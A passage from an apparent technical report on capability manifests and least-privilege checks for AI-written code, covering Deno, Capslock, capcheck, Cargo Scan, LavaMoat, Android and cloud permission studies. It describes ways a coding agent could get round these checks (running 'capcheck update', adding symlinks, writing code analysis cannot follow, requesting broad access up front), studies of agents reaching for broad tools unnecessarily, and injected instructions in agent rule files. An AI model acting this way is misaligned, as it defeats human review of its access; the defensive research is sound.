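Deno 2.0 added import permissions through the flag `--allow-import`. By default, Deno now loads code only from a short list of hosts and only over encrypted connections. (The study had found 39 packages that used unencrypted ones.) The hosts include GitHub's servers for individual files, where anyone can publish code. Deno's developers say they don't expect that attackers can extract data through addresses on these hosts. A user can replace the default list with a shorter one, or use `--cached-only` to prevent new downloads. Deno's documentation is inconsistent about whether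 the host list applies to a program's initial imports. Its security guide, last changed in June 2026, says these imports load without any permission check, while its permissions reference says the list applies to them. OSV's account of the fix supports the reference.

Deno only partly restricts access to system files. Version 1.43 required full permissions to access several system folders, including `/etc`, which holds much of a Unix system's configuration. The current documentation still describes special rules for `/proc`, `/dev` and `/sys`, but one of its examples grants access to `/etc` with an ordinary read flag, so Deno seems to have relaxed the rule for that folder. The documentation describes no special protection for start-up scripts in a user's home folder, so a plain `--allow-write` still appears to give a program a way to run code outside the sandbox.

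Symbolic links remain the largest difference between the study's advice and Deno's behaviour. Deno still checks the link's location rather than its target, except for links to certain system paths. If the invoices folder contains a link to `/finance/payroll`, the invoice program can read the payroll, although the manifest lists only `/finance/invoices`. The program can't create the link itself, because that requires unrestricted read and write access. A coding agent with broader access could create it while setting up the project, without changing the manifest. The design in *Authority Is Not a String* avoids this problem by resolving links before it checks the path.

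Some of Deno's newer features encourage broad permissions. Version 2.6 introduced `dx`, a command that downloads and runs a package. `dx` grants the package all permissions unless the user passes a permission flag.

Deno's developers also continue to fix errors in the permission checks. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Deno package* lists ten flaws for 2026, and six of them let programs get around permissions. Four of the six affected only `--deny` rules, for example because Deno compared a server's name with the rule but didn't check the address that name led to. A manifest that lists only what is allowed, like the invoice program's, avoids these four. It doesn't avoid the flaw described in Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting deno package, versions &lt;2.7.12* (2026). In projects that manage their own package folder, a malicious package could read certain files outside the permitted folders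 while Deno was loading it.

Deno's developers now recommend running completely untrusted code with a combination of limited permissions, a restricted worker, the operating system's sandbox and a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own file system. If the company ran the invoice program in a virtual machine that contained only the invoices, a link to the payroll folder would fail because that folder would not be there.

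## Finding the capabilities of ordinary code by analysis

Most AI-written code is in languages such as Python, JavaScript and Go, which let any library open a file or contact a server. Deno can confine a JavaScript program as a whole, but its permission list doesn't show which library uses the network. Another approach is to leave the language unchanged and infer the manifest through static analysis. A second program examines the code, without running it, to determine what it could do.

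### How Capslock traces a capability

Capslock, which Google released in 2023, infers capabilities for programs written in Go. Versions also exist for Rust and Java, but the Go version is the most mature. It works in three steps:

1. Capslock starts from a list of functions in Go's standard library that its developers have labelled with capabilities. They label whole packages and then make exceptions. According to Capslock's documentation, everything in the `os` package has the capability `OPERATING_SYSTEM` by default, but `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, has `FILES` instead.
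2. It builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, across the program and all its dependencies.
3. It searches the graph for chains of calls that end at a labelled function, and reports the capabilities it finds for each package.

Capslock's *Examples* shows what happened when the developers ran the tool on its own code. One of the capabilities it reported was `EXEC`, the power to start other programs. The call path, with shortened names and a note of where each function comes from, was:

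```
main                 (Capslock)
LoadPackages         (Capslock)
Load                 (a Go library for loading code)
defaultDriver        (the same library)
findExternalDriver   (the same library)
Run                  (Go's standard library)
```

Each function calls the one below it, and `Run` starts another program. Capslock's own code never calls `Run` directly. It loads the code it analyses with a Go library, which calls `Run`. A reviewer who wants to know why Capslock can start other programs needs to look at six functions.

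Longer paths are easier to misread. The same document gives a 13-function path for `OPERATING_SYSTEM`, attributes the capability to a library called `protobuf`, and says this isn't surprising. But none of the functions in the path belongs to `protobuf`. The explanation may be left over from an older version of the example, and the capability is probably harmless. Still, someone who knows the tool well explained an entry in a way that its call path contradicts.

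If the AI tool had written the invoice program in Go, Capslock's report would include `FILES` and `NETWORK`. `FILES` covers reading or changing any file, and `NETWORK` covers any server. The report would include the same two entries for a version that uploaded the payroll folder to a stranger. The list is about as vague as a WASI world, though the call paths show which libraries use each capability.

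### False alarms and misses

In the notation used earlier, $C$ is the set of actions a program can take and $M$ is the set its manifest covers. A false alarm is an action in $M$ but not in $C$, and it makes the manifest less tight. A miss is an action in $C$ but not in $M$, and it makes the manifest incomplete. No analysis can avoid both in every program, because no general method can determine exactly which lines of a program can run.

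Capslock's *Caveats* describes two common causes of false alarms. One is code that the program contains but never uses:

```go
func Rates(offline bool) Table {
    if offline {
        return readCache()   // opens a file
    }
    return download()        // opens a connection
}
```

If the program always passes `false`, it never opens the file, but Capslock treats both branches as possible and reports `FILES`. The other cause is dynamic calls, where the function that runs depends on a value's type. A call to `source.Read()` might read from memory, a file or a network connection. Capslock computes the types `source` could have, but may include some that never occur on that path.

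The analysis misses capabilities in code it can't follow. With reflection, a Go program can select at run time which method to call. A tool that reads Go also can't analyze native code, which is written in C or assembly. In most such cases, Capslock reports the feature itself as a capability, such as `REFLECT` or `CGO` (Go's mechanism for calling C). It does the same for unsafe pointers, which can overwrite any part of the program's memory, including its code.

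These entries are better than no warning, but they don't tell the reader much, because most uses of unsafe pointers are for simple tasks and the entry looks the same for code that could do anything. The entries are also common. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* gives sample output for a project with 45 packages. The output lists 11 capabilities, including `REFLECT`, `UNSAFE_POINTER`, `ARBITRARY_EXECUTION` and `UNANALYZED`, so a reviewer couldn't use it to rule anything out. There is also at least one problem that Capslock doesn't warn about. If two threads change certain kinds of variable at the same moment, the program can end up calling any function.

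JavaScript is harder to analyse because programs can build names as they run. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) describes a tool that infers and enforces capabilities for Node.js packages. The prototype infers them by searching for imports of system modules and for the words `fetch`, `eval` and `process`. A message to the user that contains the word "process" can cause a false alarm. The search would miss a line such as `require("f" + "s")`, which loads the file module.

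Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella (2025), in *GoLeash*, compared Capslock with their own tool, which runs a Go program and records which package makes each request to the operating system. They took five programs, including Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and inserted data-stealing code into one package at a time. A tool detected the change if the new code needed a capability that the tool hadn't already attributed to that package. The table adds up their results for the five programs:

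| Packages | Number | Detected by GoLeash | Detected by Capslock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tools could analyse | 288 | 284 | 176 |
| Ran, but missing from Capslock's call graph | 365 | 364 | none |
| In Capslock's call graph, but never ran | 1,056 | none | 725 |

Much of the gap in the top row arises because Capslock treats reading and writing files as one capability, so a package that already reads files can start writing them without any change in the list. A false alarm can also hide a change. If Capslock already lists network access for a package because of a branch that never runs, adding real network code doesn't change the list. Cesarano and colleagues say that the packages in the middle row are typically ones that programs reach through reflection or plug-ins.

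The comparison favours GoLeash somewhat, since it learned what was normal from the same workloads that the researchers used in the test. Like Deno's permission log, GoLeash can't detect anything in code that doesn't run. The researchers recommend using both kinds of tool.

### An inferred manifest does not restrain the code

Deno stops a program that tries to go beyond its permissions. Capslock can't do this, because it isn't present when the program runs. If Capslock misses a call that opens a connection, the program can still open the connection.

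The manifest can also describe code other than the code that runs. Cesarano and colleagues recount an attack in which someone published a Go package with a name similar to that of BoltDB, a popular database. The package worked as a database but also let the attacker run commands on the user's machine. Once Go's download service had stored a copy, the attacker changed the public repository to point to a clean version. Anyone who then analysed the repository would have found a harmless database, but the download service kept supplying the malicious version for years. Capslock's developers advise running the tool from inside the project's folder, so that it reads the same versions as the build. The results also depend on the operating system, because a Go project can include files that the compiler uses only on one system, such as Windows.

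Even a perfectly accurate inferred manifest doesn't show what the program is for. If the AI tool writes a program that steals data, the analysis will list the capabilities the theft requires, and a person has to notice that the task doesn't need them.

### Capability diffs and lock files

A capability list for a large project can be too long to judge as a whole, but a reviewer can more easily judge one new entry. When Google announced Capslock, one of the uses it suggested was to watch for new capabilities when a dependency changes. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) documents a tool that does this automatically. A developer first runs `capcheck init`, which uses Capslock to analyse the project and saves the result in a lock file, `capcheck.lock.json`, alongside the code. After each later change, the build system runs the analysis again and compares the result with this baseline. If a new capability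 has appeared, the build fails. For the invoice program, the error might look like this:

```
capcheck: 1 new capability since baseline

  example.com/invoices gained EXEC
    main.go:14:2         main.main
    parser/pdf.go:52:9   parser.ReadAll
                         github.com/example/pdftext.Extract
                         os/exec.Command
```

The reviewer can see that a library for extracting text from PDF files has started to run another program. Someone accepts the change by running `capcheck update` and saving the new lock file. Deno's lock file detects every change to a dependency's code but doesn't show which changes matter.

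New capabilities seem to be rare in updates. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that fewer than 2% of new versions of Go packages add one. Cornelissen and Balliu examined up to 1,000 commits (saved changes) in each of six JavaScript server projects. Developers would have had a total of 1,007 new capabilities to review, of which only 24 came from updates to packages the projects already used and 983 came with newly added packages. One project, `koa`, accounted for 807 of the 1,007. The amount of review therefore depends mostly on how many packages a project, or its AI tool, adds.

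However, the recommended settings for capcheck would miss a lot. The documentation says most projects will want to ignore the "noisy" capabilities and watch only a few, such as `EXEC` and `CGO`. Its sample configuration ignores `FILES` and `NETWORK`. With those settings, a program that had never used the network could start uploading files, and the build would still pass.

Adding up capabilities across dependencies can hide changes too. In August 2022, an attacker copied thousands of GitHub projects and added malicious code to them. In Go projects, the code was typically a short function that sent the computer's environment variables to a server and ran whatever commands came back. Capslock finds eight capabilities in this function, but the ordinary 45-package project in Capslock's sample output already has seven of them. If one of that project's dependencies had contained the function, the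 project's combined list would have gained only `MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE`, which covers changes such as setting an environment variable.

By default, capcheck reports a change only when one of the project's packages gains a capability, whether directly or through a dependency. The invoice program's main package already has `FILES` and `NETWORK`, so its entry wouldn't change if the parser started to use the network. If the parser were in a separate package, capcheck would report the change, because that package would gain `NETWORK`. Developers can also have capcheck report each new function that reaches an existing capability, but the lock file is then much larger and changes more often.

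A coding agent could also clear the error by running `capcheck update`. As with Deno's configuration file and Wassette's policy, the lock file protects the project only if a person has to approve changes to it. Unless the developer passes `--strict`, capcheck also ignores capabilities that disappear. GoCap, a similar tool with a shorter manifest, reports an error if an entry is no longer needed, so old entries don't build up.

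### Cargo Scan: finding the lines to read

Capability lists can help a reviewer decide which packages deserve attention, but a suspicious package might still contain thousands of lines. Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Rust Crates Effectively*, present Cargo Scan, a tool that picks out the lines to inspect. It works on crates, as Rust's packages are called. Haskell and Flix record effects in types, but Cargo Scan finds them by analysing ordinary Rust code. It recognises three kinds:

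| Kind of effect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | Following a raw pointer, or calling a function written in C |
| System | Using the standard library to open a file, make a connection or start a program |
| Higher-order | Creating a function value whose body contains other effects |

Rust normally prevents code from corrupting memory, but programmers can bypass some of its protections inside blocks marked `unsafe`. Cargo Scan counts these blocks as effects because mistakes in them can let an attacker take over the program. Higher-order effects involve functions that a program stores or passes around as values. Cargo Scan flags where the program creates such a function, so the reviewer can inspect it once instead of everywhere the program might call it. Changing a variable doesn't count as an effect because Rust's type system already controls most such changes.

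The reviewer goes through the effects in a code editor and gives each one a label. An effect is safe or unsafe if the surrounding code settles the matter. For example, reading the third item of a list without Rust's usual check is safe if the line above has confirmed that the list has three items. The remaining label, caller-checked, is for cases like this:

```rust
fn load(path: &Path) -> String {
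    std::fs::read_to_string(path).unwrap()
}
```

`load` might read a settings file or a private key, depending on the path it receives. Like the Unix `cp` command, it receives only a name, so a reviewer can't judge it without knowing where the name comes from. When a reviewer labels the effect caller-checked, Cargo Scan adds every function that calls `load` to the list of places to inspect.

Zoghbi and colleagues ran Cargo Scan on the 10,000 most downloaded crates and found no effects in 3,434 of them and fewer than ten in another 2,778. About 85% of all effects were in roughly 3% of the crates, some of which consist mainly of declarations for calling C libraries.

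The Cargo Scan paper concludes that the 3,434 crates are safe to use without any human review, but its scans don't support this. Cargo Scan analysed each crate without its dependencies, so a crate with no effects of its own could still call another crate that opens files. It also doesn't analyse build scripts, which run on the developer's computer during compilation, so an attacker could hide malicious code in the build script of an otherwise harmless crate.

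### The audit of hyper

To see how much work the tool saves, Zoghbi and colleagues used it to audit `hyper`, a popular library for web clients and servers. The library and all its dependencies total about 160,000 lines in 30 packages.

In one of two audits, the researchers examined every effect in `hyper`'s default version and its dependencies, seven packages in all. On average, 30.8% of a package's effects were caller-checked. (The paper's introduction gives this as a share of functions, but the detailed results give it as a share of effects.) The researchers had to look at an average of 3.1 places per effect, including the effect itself. In packages where they had reviewed every effect, an average of 5.2% of the public functions were caller-checked, so anyone who used those functions would have to do some checking too.

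The other audit covered all 30 packages but didn't require a full review of each one. Cargo Scan first treated every effect in the dependencies as caller-checked, then showed the reviewers only the effects that `hyper` could reach. This left 17 packages with something to inspect. The median share of a package's code that reviewers had to read was 0.2% according to the paper's abstract and 0.4% according to its results section, counting every line of any function they had to look at.

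Both figures understate the work involved. The median is close to zero because 13 of the 30 packages need no review; the mean was 13.1%. The reviewers also had to read 1,453 lines in `hyper` itself and 1,425 in `bytes`, one of its dependencies. That is far more than the 320 lines that 0.2% of 160,000 would suggest, though still a small fraction of the total. Zoghbi and colleagues also say that, in more than a year of use on a commercial security product, the tool cut reviews of new crates from several days to a few hours, but they give no measurements.

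Cargo Scan doesn't yet produce a diff between two versions of a crate, so it is better suited to a first review than to reviewing the frequent edits an AI tool makes.

### The rust-embed flaw

A flaw disclosed in 2021 in the `rust-embed` library shows why a list of dangerous lines isn't enough. The library lets a program include files from a chosen folder, such as the images for a website. The finished program contains these files, but during development the library reads them from disk, and it is supposed to read only from that folder.

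According to RustSec's *RustEmbed generated get method allows for directory traversal when reading files* (2021), the library's `get` method didn't check that a requested file was inside the folder it was meant to read from. An attacker who could choose the file name could therefore read any file that the program could. For example, requesting `../../../etc/passwd` could return the computer's list of user accounts.

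The code was spread across several crates. The line that opened the file was in a function called `read_file_from_fs`, in a helper crate. That function reads whatever file its caller requests, and there is nothing wrong with it on its own. The mistake was in another crate, in code that passed on the file name without checking it. A tool that lists only the places where a program opens files would lead the reviewer to the helper function and no further. With Cargo Scan, the reviewer could label the function caller-checked and then see the code that calls it. They would still have to notice that a check was missing. (Zoghbi and colleagues use the flaw as an illustration, and don't report a trial in which reviewers found it this way.)

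The developers fixed the flaw by checking that the file's real location was inside the folder. The library needed to read files both before and after the fix, so a capability list like Capslock's wouldn't have changed.

### LavaMoat: a policy for each package

LavaMoat combines an inferred manifest with enforcement, for JavaScript programs. It scans a program's dependencies and writes a file, `policy.json`, that lists what each package uses. If the invoice program were in JavaScript, the file might contain:

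```json
{
  "resources": {
    "invoice-parser": {
      "builtin": { "fs.readFile": true }
    },
    "rate-client": {
      "globals": { "fetch": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The parser can use one function from the file module, `readFile`, and the rate client can use `fetch` to make web requests. When the program runs, LavaMoat puts each package in a separate compartment that contains only the functions and other packages on that package's list. The parser can't call `fetch`, so it can't send the invoices anywhere on its own. LavaMoat also freezes JavaScript's built-in objects, because a malicious package could otherwise alter them to interfere with the rest of the program.

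Enforcement changes the effect of mistakes in the analysis. If LavaMoat misses something a package needs, the package stops working, and a developer has to grant the missing access in a second file, `policy-override.json`. A false alarm gives the package access it doesn't need, which the developer can remove in the same file. The policy doesn't identify particular folders or servers, though, so the parser could read the payroll, and the rate client could contact any server.

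LavaMoat's method also depends on someone reading the policy. It grants each package access to whatever its code appears to use, even if that code is malicious, and developers normally generate a new policy after each update. The `--autorun` command-line option generates a policy and immediately runs the program with it, leaving no time for review.

Cornelissen and Balliu's results suggest that stopping malware often depends on that review. They tested NodeShield, which also enforces a capability list for each package, on 67 samples of JavaScript malware and report that it could have stopped 66. When an attacker had added malicious code to an existing package, the list from the previous version was usually enough to block it. The exception was `node-ipc`, whose earlier version already had the file and network access that the attack used. But many of the other packages had been malicious from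 the start, so their inferred lists could include everything the attack needed. Stopping those attacks depended on a developer refusing some of the capabilities.

LavaMoat has a more basic limitation for AI-written code. *Using Policies*, in LavaMoat's documentation, says that the policy restricts only dependencies, not the application's own code. If the AI tool wrote the six hundred lines of the invoice program as the application, those lines could do anything Node.js allows. LavaMoat would restrict most of the AI's code if a company had the tool write it as separate packages and a person wrote a short main file.

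### How far this applies to code written by AI

These studies mostly cover packages that people published for others to use. The results apply fairly directly to the libraries in an AI-written program, since a library has the same capabilities whether a person or an AI tool chose it. There is less evidence about the code that the AI tool writes itself.

The share of harmless code is likely to be different in new applications. Popular crates often do one small job, such as converting numbers to text, and many can do it without any effects. An application has to connect such pieces to files, servers and users, so it is less likely to be free of effects than a popular crate. The finding that fewer than 2% of updates add a capability comes from published versions of existing packages. An AI tool that is still building a program may add capabilities much more often. The program's first version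 also has no earlier version to compare with, so a person has to judge the whole list of capabilities, as with a package that might have been malicious from the start.

In *Crustify* (2026), AI agents wrote Rust bindings for two large C libraries, `libgit2` and `ffmpeg`, so that Rust programs could use them. In the part of the bindings meant for other programs, only 1.6% and 0.4% of the public functions, respectively, were unsafe, meaning that callers must follow extra rules to avoid corrupting memory. This suggests that AI agents can keep unsafe operations behind a mostly safe interface, which would leave reviewers fewer callers to check. But the researchers had designed these agents for this purpose, and a developer worked with the agents. The figures also don't cover access to files or the network, which Rust doesn't treat as unsafe.

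None of these studies tested whether a coding agent would write code that the analysis can't follow, either by accident or to get a failing build to pass. A company could reduce this risk by making the build fail whenever the AI's own code uses reflection, unsafe pointers or native code. Human programmers might find such a rule too restrictive, but an AI tool can easily rewrite the code. McClintock and Dethridge also recommend designing packages so that callers pass them the files they need, much as Joe-E requires. The invoice parser could then receive an open folder instead of a path, and its code wouldn't have to open files by name.

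## Manifests that ask for more than the program needs

Deno and WASI can stop a program from going beyond its manifest, but the manifest's author can still ask for more access than the program needs. Android phones provide some of the best early evidence on how often and why authors do this.

### The Android manifest

Every Android app contains a file called `AndroidManifest.xml`, which lists the permissions the app wants. An app that reads the user's contacts needs this line:

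```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CONTACTS" />
```

Android refuses an app's attempts to read contacts unless the app's manifest has a line requesting that permission. In 2011, users saw the list of requested permissions when they installed an app, and they could accept all of it or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Some, such as changing the wallpaper, could only annoy the user. Android classed others, such as sending text messages, as dangerous, and reserved the most powerful for apps that came with the phone.

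In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues investigated whether developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. They had to know which permissions each function in Android's library required, but the documentation covered only 78 functions. So they modified Android to record every permission check and wrote automated tests that ran 85% of the library's functions. When a function triggered a check, they tested it both with and without the permission. The resulting map covers 1,259 functions that check permissions.

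Their tool, Stowaway, finds the library functions that a finished app calls and looks them up in this map. The result is the largest set of permissions the app could need, and any permission in its manifest outside that set is an over-request. Like Capslock, Stowaway infers capabilities by static analysis, but it then compares them with the manifest the developer wrote.

Felt and colleagues ran Stowaway on 940 apps and found that about a third requested unnecessary permissions. They checked 40 of the apps by hand and found that only 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer. The true share of over-privileged apps could be higher, because Stowaway counts a permission as needed even if the code that uses it can never run.

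### Why developers asked for too much

Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers were trying to request the right permissions but found the system confusing. Developers often requested two permissions with similar names when they needed only one, such as those for checking the state of the network and of the Wi-Fi connection. Other developers requested permission for something that another app did for them. Of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission.

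Some developers left in permissions they had used only for testing, and others copied mistakes from the web. In May 2011, the third Google result for one Android message wrongly said that receiving it required a permission. AI models learn from public code and forum posts, so they could repeat such errors.

Developers also had a reason to over-request on purpose. Android didn't install an update automatically if the new version asked for more permissions, so a developer could avoid later interruptions by asking for everything at the start. Reviewing capability diffs could create the same incentive. If every new line in a manifest has to wait for a person's approval, an AI tool could finish sooner by requesting broad access in the first version.

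A year later, Wei, Gomez and colleagues, in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, used Stowaway to follow 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions. They found that 25.2% of the apps were over-privileged throughout, 19.6% became over-privileged, and 11.6% stopped being so. The over-privileged share rose from about 37% to about 45%. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times, and they rarely did either in response to changes in Android.

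Part of the rise may be measurement error. Permission to use NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, was one of the permissions most often added by apps that became over-privileged. Android introduced it after version 2.2, the version Felt and colleagues had mapped. Unless Wei and colleagues updated the map, Stowaway would have flagged the NFC permission as unnecessary even in apps that needed it.

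### Why counting lines can mislead

A simple way to measure over-requests is the excess share. If a manifest requests $r$ permissions and the program doesn't need $u$ of them, the excess share is $u/r$. Suppose the AI tool writes this manifest for the invoice program:

```
read     /finance/invoices/
read     /finance/logo.png
connect  rates.example
connect  mirror.example
write    /finance/summary.csv
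write    /finance/invoices.log
```

The logo is left over from an earlier version, the mirror is a second copy of the exchange-rate server, and nobody reads the log. The program needs three of the six lines, so the excess share is $3/6$, or 50%. Now suppose the tool writes this manifest instead:

```
read     /
connect  *
write    /finance/
```

The program needs to read, write and connect to something, so it would fail if any of these lines were removed. The excess share is therefore $0/3$, or 0%, but the manifest lets the program read every file on the computer and send it to any server. The first manifest is far safer, even though its score is worse.

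GitHub access has the same problem. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes an agent whose user gives it a GitHub access token with the single permission `repo`. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. The excess share is 0% if we count permissions, because the task needs the only one granted, but about 95% ($38/40$) if we count tools. Neither figure includes access to the other repositories, which may be the most dangerous part of the grant.

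In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) studied 789 open-source programs for Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short functions on demand. Their tool works much like Stowaway. It finds each program's calls to Amazon's services and compares the permissions those calls need with the ones the developer granted. A developer can grant every action on a service with a wildcard, which the tool expands before counting. For example, `s3:*` counts as 106 permissions because it covers 106 actions on Amazon's file storage.

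Counted this way, the programs had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, so 99.65% were excess. Wildcards account for much of this. The median number of permissions granted was 9 and the median needed was 1, and in programs without wildcards about 62% of permissions were excess. The study reports that 47.7% of the programs had more permissions than they needed, but that only 26.1% had permissions closely matching their needs, so the true share of programs with excess permissions may be higher.

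Even the expanded count seems to cover only types of action, not the data they apply to. Permission to read a stored file counts once, whether it covers one folder or the whole account. Of the 789 programs, 354 had at least one rule that applied to everything in the account.

The excess share also depends on whether it is measured for each function or for the whole program. One program in the study had five functions that shared six permissions, but each function needed only one, so the excess share for each function is $5/6$. If each function needs a different permission, the program needs five of the six, and its excess share is only $1/6$. Nearly 89% of the programs gave all their functions the same permissions, as Deno does with the code in a thread.

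Sometimes there isn't a single smallest grant to compare with. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, treats one grant as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does and more. A program that looks up a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data, and the other allows 565 read-only operations across 27 services. Neither is smaller by Xu's definition, and both allow much more than the task needs. In the notation used earlier, no available manifest satisfies $M \subseteq N$, so the reviewer has to choose which excess to accept.

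Xu found no single smallest grant for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft's Graph service and 3% on Google's. Xu generated these tasks from the companies' permission tables, so the percentages may be higher or lower for real programs. Microsoft's permission ratings, which run from 1 to 4, often don't help with the choice. For one task, either of two permissions would be enough, and both have the top rating, although one gives access to 355 parts of the service and the other to 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

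### Agents that choose a broader tool than they need

AI agents also over-reach when they choose tools for their own work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, three with narrow powers and three with broad ones. For example, an agent asked about a calendar entry might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that can also reach email and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed a broad one. One of those two models was also among the models tested.

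The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary problems, such as connection errors, and gave the agent up to five turns. They recorded how often it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Of the 11 models they tested, six did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were all below 10%.

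GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after errors in another 48. Some of these switches seem reasonable, since an agent that has had errors from two narrow tools doesn't know whether the third will work. But a company might not want an agent to use administrator access just because of a connection error.

Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies:

- **General safety training.** They trained two models to refuse harmful requests. The rate of unnecessary broad tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.
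- **Instructions.** They told models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before moving to broader ones. This reduced the rate, but it helped less once the narrow tools had started to fail.
- **Training on the choice itself.** They trained models on examples of choosing narrow tools, then rewarded them for doing so in simulated tasks. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests hardly changed.

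All 11 models are older than today's leading ones, which may behave differently. The study also covers only the agent's own tool use, which is weak evidence of what permissions its code would request.

### Models that write permission lists

Deciding in advance which files a job will need is closer to writing a manifest. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, with 120 realistic command-line jobs. For each job, a model had to list the files an agent should be able to read, write or run. Lists from leading models often left out access the job required and also included access it didn't, some of it to sensitive files. Giving the models more time to reason didn't fix this. Some models more consistently listed too much, and others too little.

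Splitting the work into two steps made attacks less successful for every model tested. The model first went through the job and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed those it couldn't justify. For models that had been too strict, this also raised the success rate on sensitive jobs by up to 15.8%.

Models are better at avoiding excess permissions when they can choose from a list. Xu gave six leading models a choice of permission sets, each sufficient for the task, and in 99% of 1,708 decisions they chose a set with no smaller alternative by Xu's definition. In 22% of decisions, though, another set was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures, which included how many operations a set allowed and how many services it reached.

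These studies concern the access given to an agent, not to the software it writes. There seems to be no equivalent of the Android study for AI-written apps or infrastructure code, the files that set up servers and their permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta don't separate AI-written programs from the rest. Yang and colleagues cite developers' reports of AI-written apps with overly broad access to their databases and stored files, but these reports are anecdotes, including a Reddit post about four startups. Nobody yet knows whether AI tools request more access than human developers do.

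### Removing permissions one at a time

If a company has good tests for a program, it can look for over-requests by removing a permission and running the program again. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, developed a version of this for coding agents in September. Many projects contain rule files that tell agents how to work on the code, and an attacker can add instructions to them, such as uploading a file before starting work. Aletheia uses a language model to turn the rules into a list of permissions. It runs the agent once with all of them, then once more for each permission with that permission removed. It calls a permission unnecessary if three things are true:

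- The result passes the tests when the agent has every permission.
- The result still passes without this permission.
- Removing the permission really does reduce the agent's access.

The last condition is needed because permissions can overlap. If a manifest includes both `/finance/` and `/finance/invoices/`, the program can still read the invoices after someone removes the second line, so a passing test wouldn't show whether the program needs them.

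With $n$ permissions, the method takes $n+1$ runs. For the six-line invoice manifest, that is 7 runs, while testing every possible combination would take $2^6 = 64$. The results for the single removals would be:

| Line removed | Does the program still work? |
|---|---|
| `read /finance/invoices/` | No |
| `read /finance/logo.png` | Yes |
| `connect rates.example` | Yes, using the mirror |
| `connect mirror.example` | Yes, using the main server |
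| `write /finance/summary.csv` | No |
| `write /finance/invoices.log` | Yes |

Four lines appear unnecessary, but if the company removed all four, the program couldn't get any exchange rates. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with two editing tools and say that Aletheia doesn't find the smallest set. The company could avoid the problem by leaving out each line the program works without before testing the next. This still takes 7 runs and ends with three lines, as long as extra permissions never make the program fail. The order of testing determines which server remains, which a person may care about because a different company might run the mirror.

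Like the excess share, removing lines one at a time misses lines that are necessary but too broad. The three-line manifest that allowed the program to read the whole disk would pass, because every line in it is necessary. To catch the problem, the test would have to replace `read /` with something narrower, such as `read /finance/invoices/`, and run the program again.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 rule files containing attacks and 85 harmless ones. It flagged all 314 attacks and only 3 of the harmless files. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. But they used only one model and one task, renaming a function. That task needs so little access that almost any extra permission is unnecessary, which makes attacks easy to detect. There may have been few false alarms partly because Aletheia always leaves some basic access in place, so a rule that requests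 only that access can't trigger an alarm.

### Permissions that a program rarely uses

Like Deno's permission log, a removal test covers only the code that runs. Suppose the invoice program reads the previous day's rates from a file on bank holidays, when `rates.example` publishes nothing. If there are eight bank holidays a year and the company tests the program on 30 randomly chosen days, the chance that none of those days is a bank holiday is about $(1 - 8/365)^{30}$, or 51%. In that case, the removal test would report that the program doesn't need the file, and the tested minimum would be too small.

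If the company deletes that line, the program will probably just fail on the next bank holiday. But if the code handles the error by treating the missing rates as zero, the program will write a wrong total without warning, which is worse.

Static analysis errs the other way, so a company can use both methods and give a reviewer only the lines where their results differ. For the invoice program, these would include the file of earlier rates, and the reviewer could ask when the program uses it. An AI tool could also write a test that simulates a bank holiday.

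### How Java gave up on detailed policies

For most of its history, Java had a permission system called the Security Manager. It originally confined applets, which were small programs that ran inside web pages, but companies could also use it to limit ordinary programs. A policy for the invoice program might begin like this:

```
grant codeBase "file:/app/invoices.jar" {
  permission java.io.FilePermission "/finance/invoices/-", "read";
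  permission java.io.FilePermission "/finance/summary.csv", "write";
  permission java.net.SocketPermission "rates.example:443", "connect";
};
```

These lines are about as clear as the original manifest. But the policy also had to cover every other protected operation, including small ones such as reading certain system settings. The Security Manager normally checked all the code in a chain of calls, so if a web library read a protected setting, both the library and the program that called it needed permission, unless the library's author had added code to exempt the caller. An update to the library could require another permission, and the program might fail until someone worked out which line to add. The line `permission java.security.AllPermission` prevented all these failures by allowing everything.

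JEP 411 proposed removing Java's Security Manager in 2021, and Java 24 permanently disabled it in March 2025. The proposal said that companies had rarely used it to protect programs on servers, and that few developers documented their code well enough to know which permissions it needed. Other reasons for the removal were that browsers had stopped supporting applets, the checks slowed programs down, and the Security Manager took a lot of work to maintain. Still, it could express tight policies, and most developers decided that writing them wasn't worth the effort.

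### Whether AI agents make tight manifests cheaper

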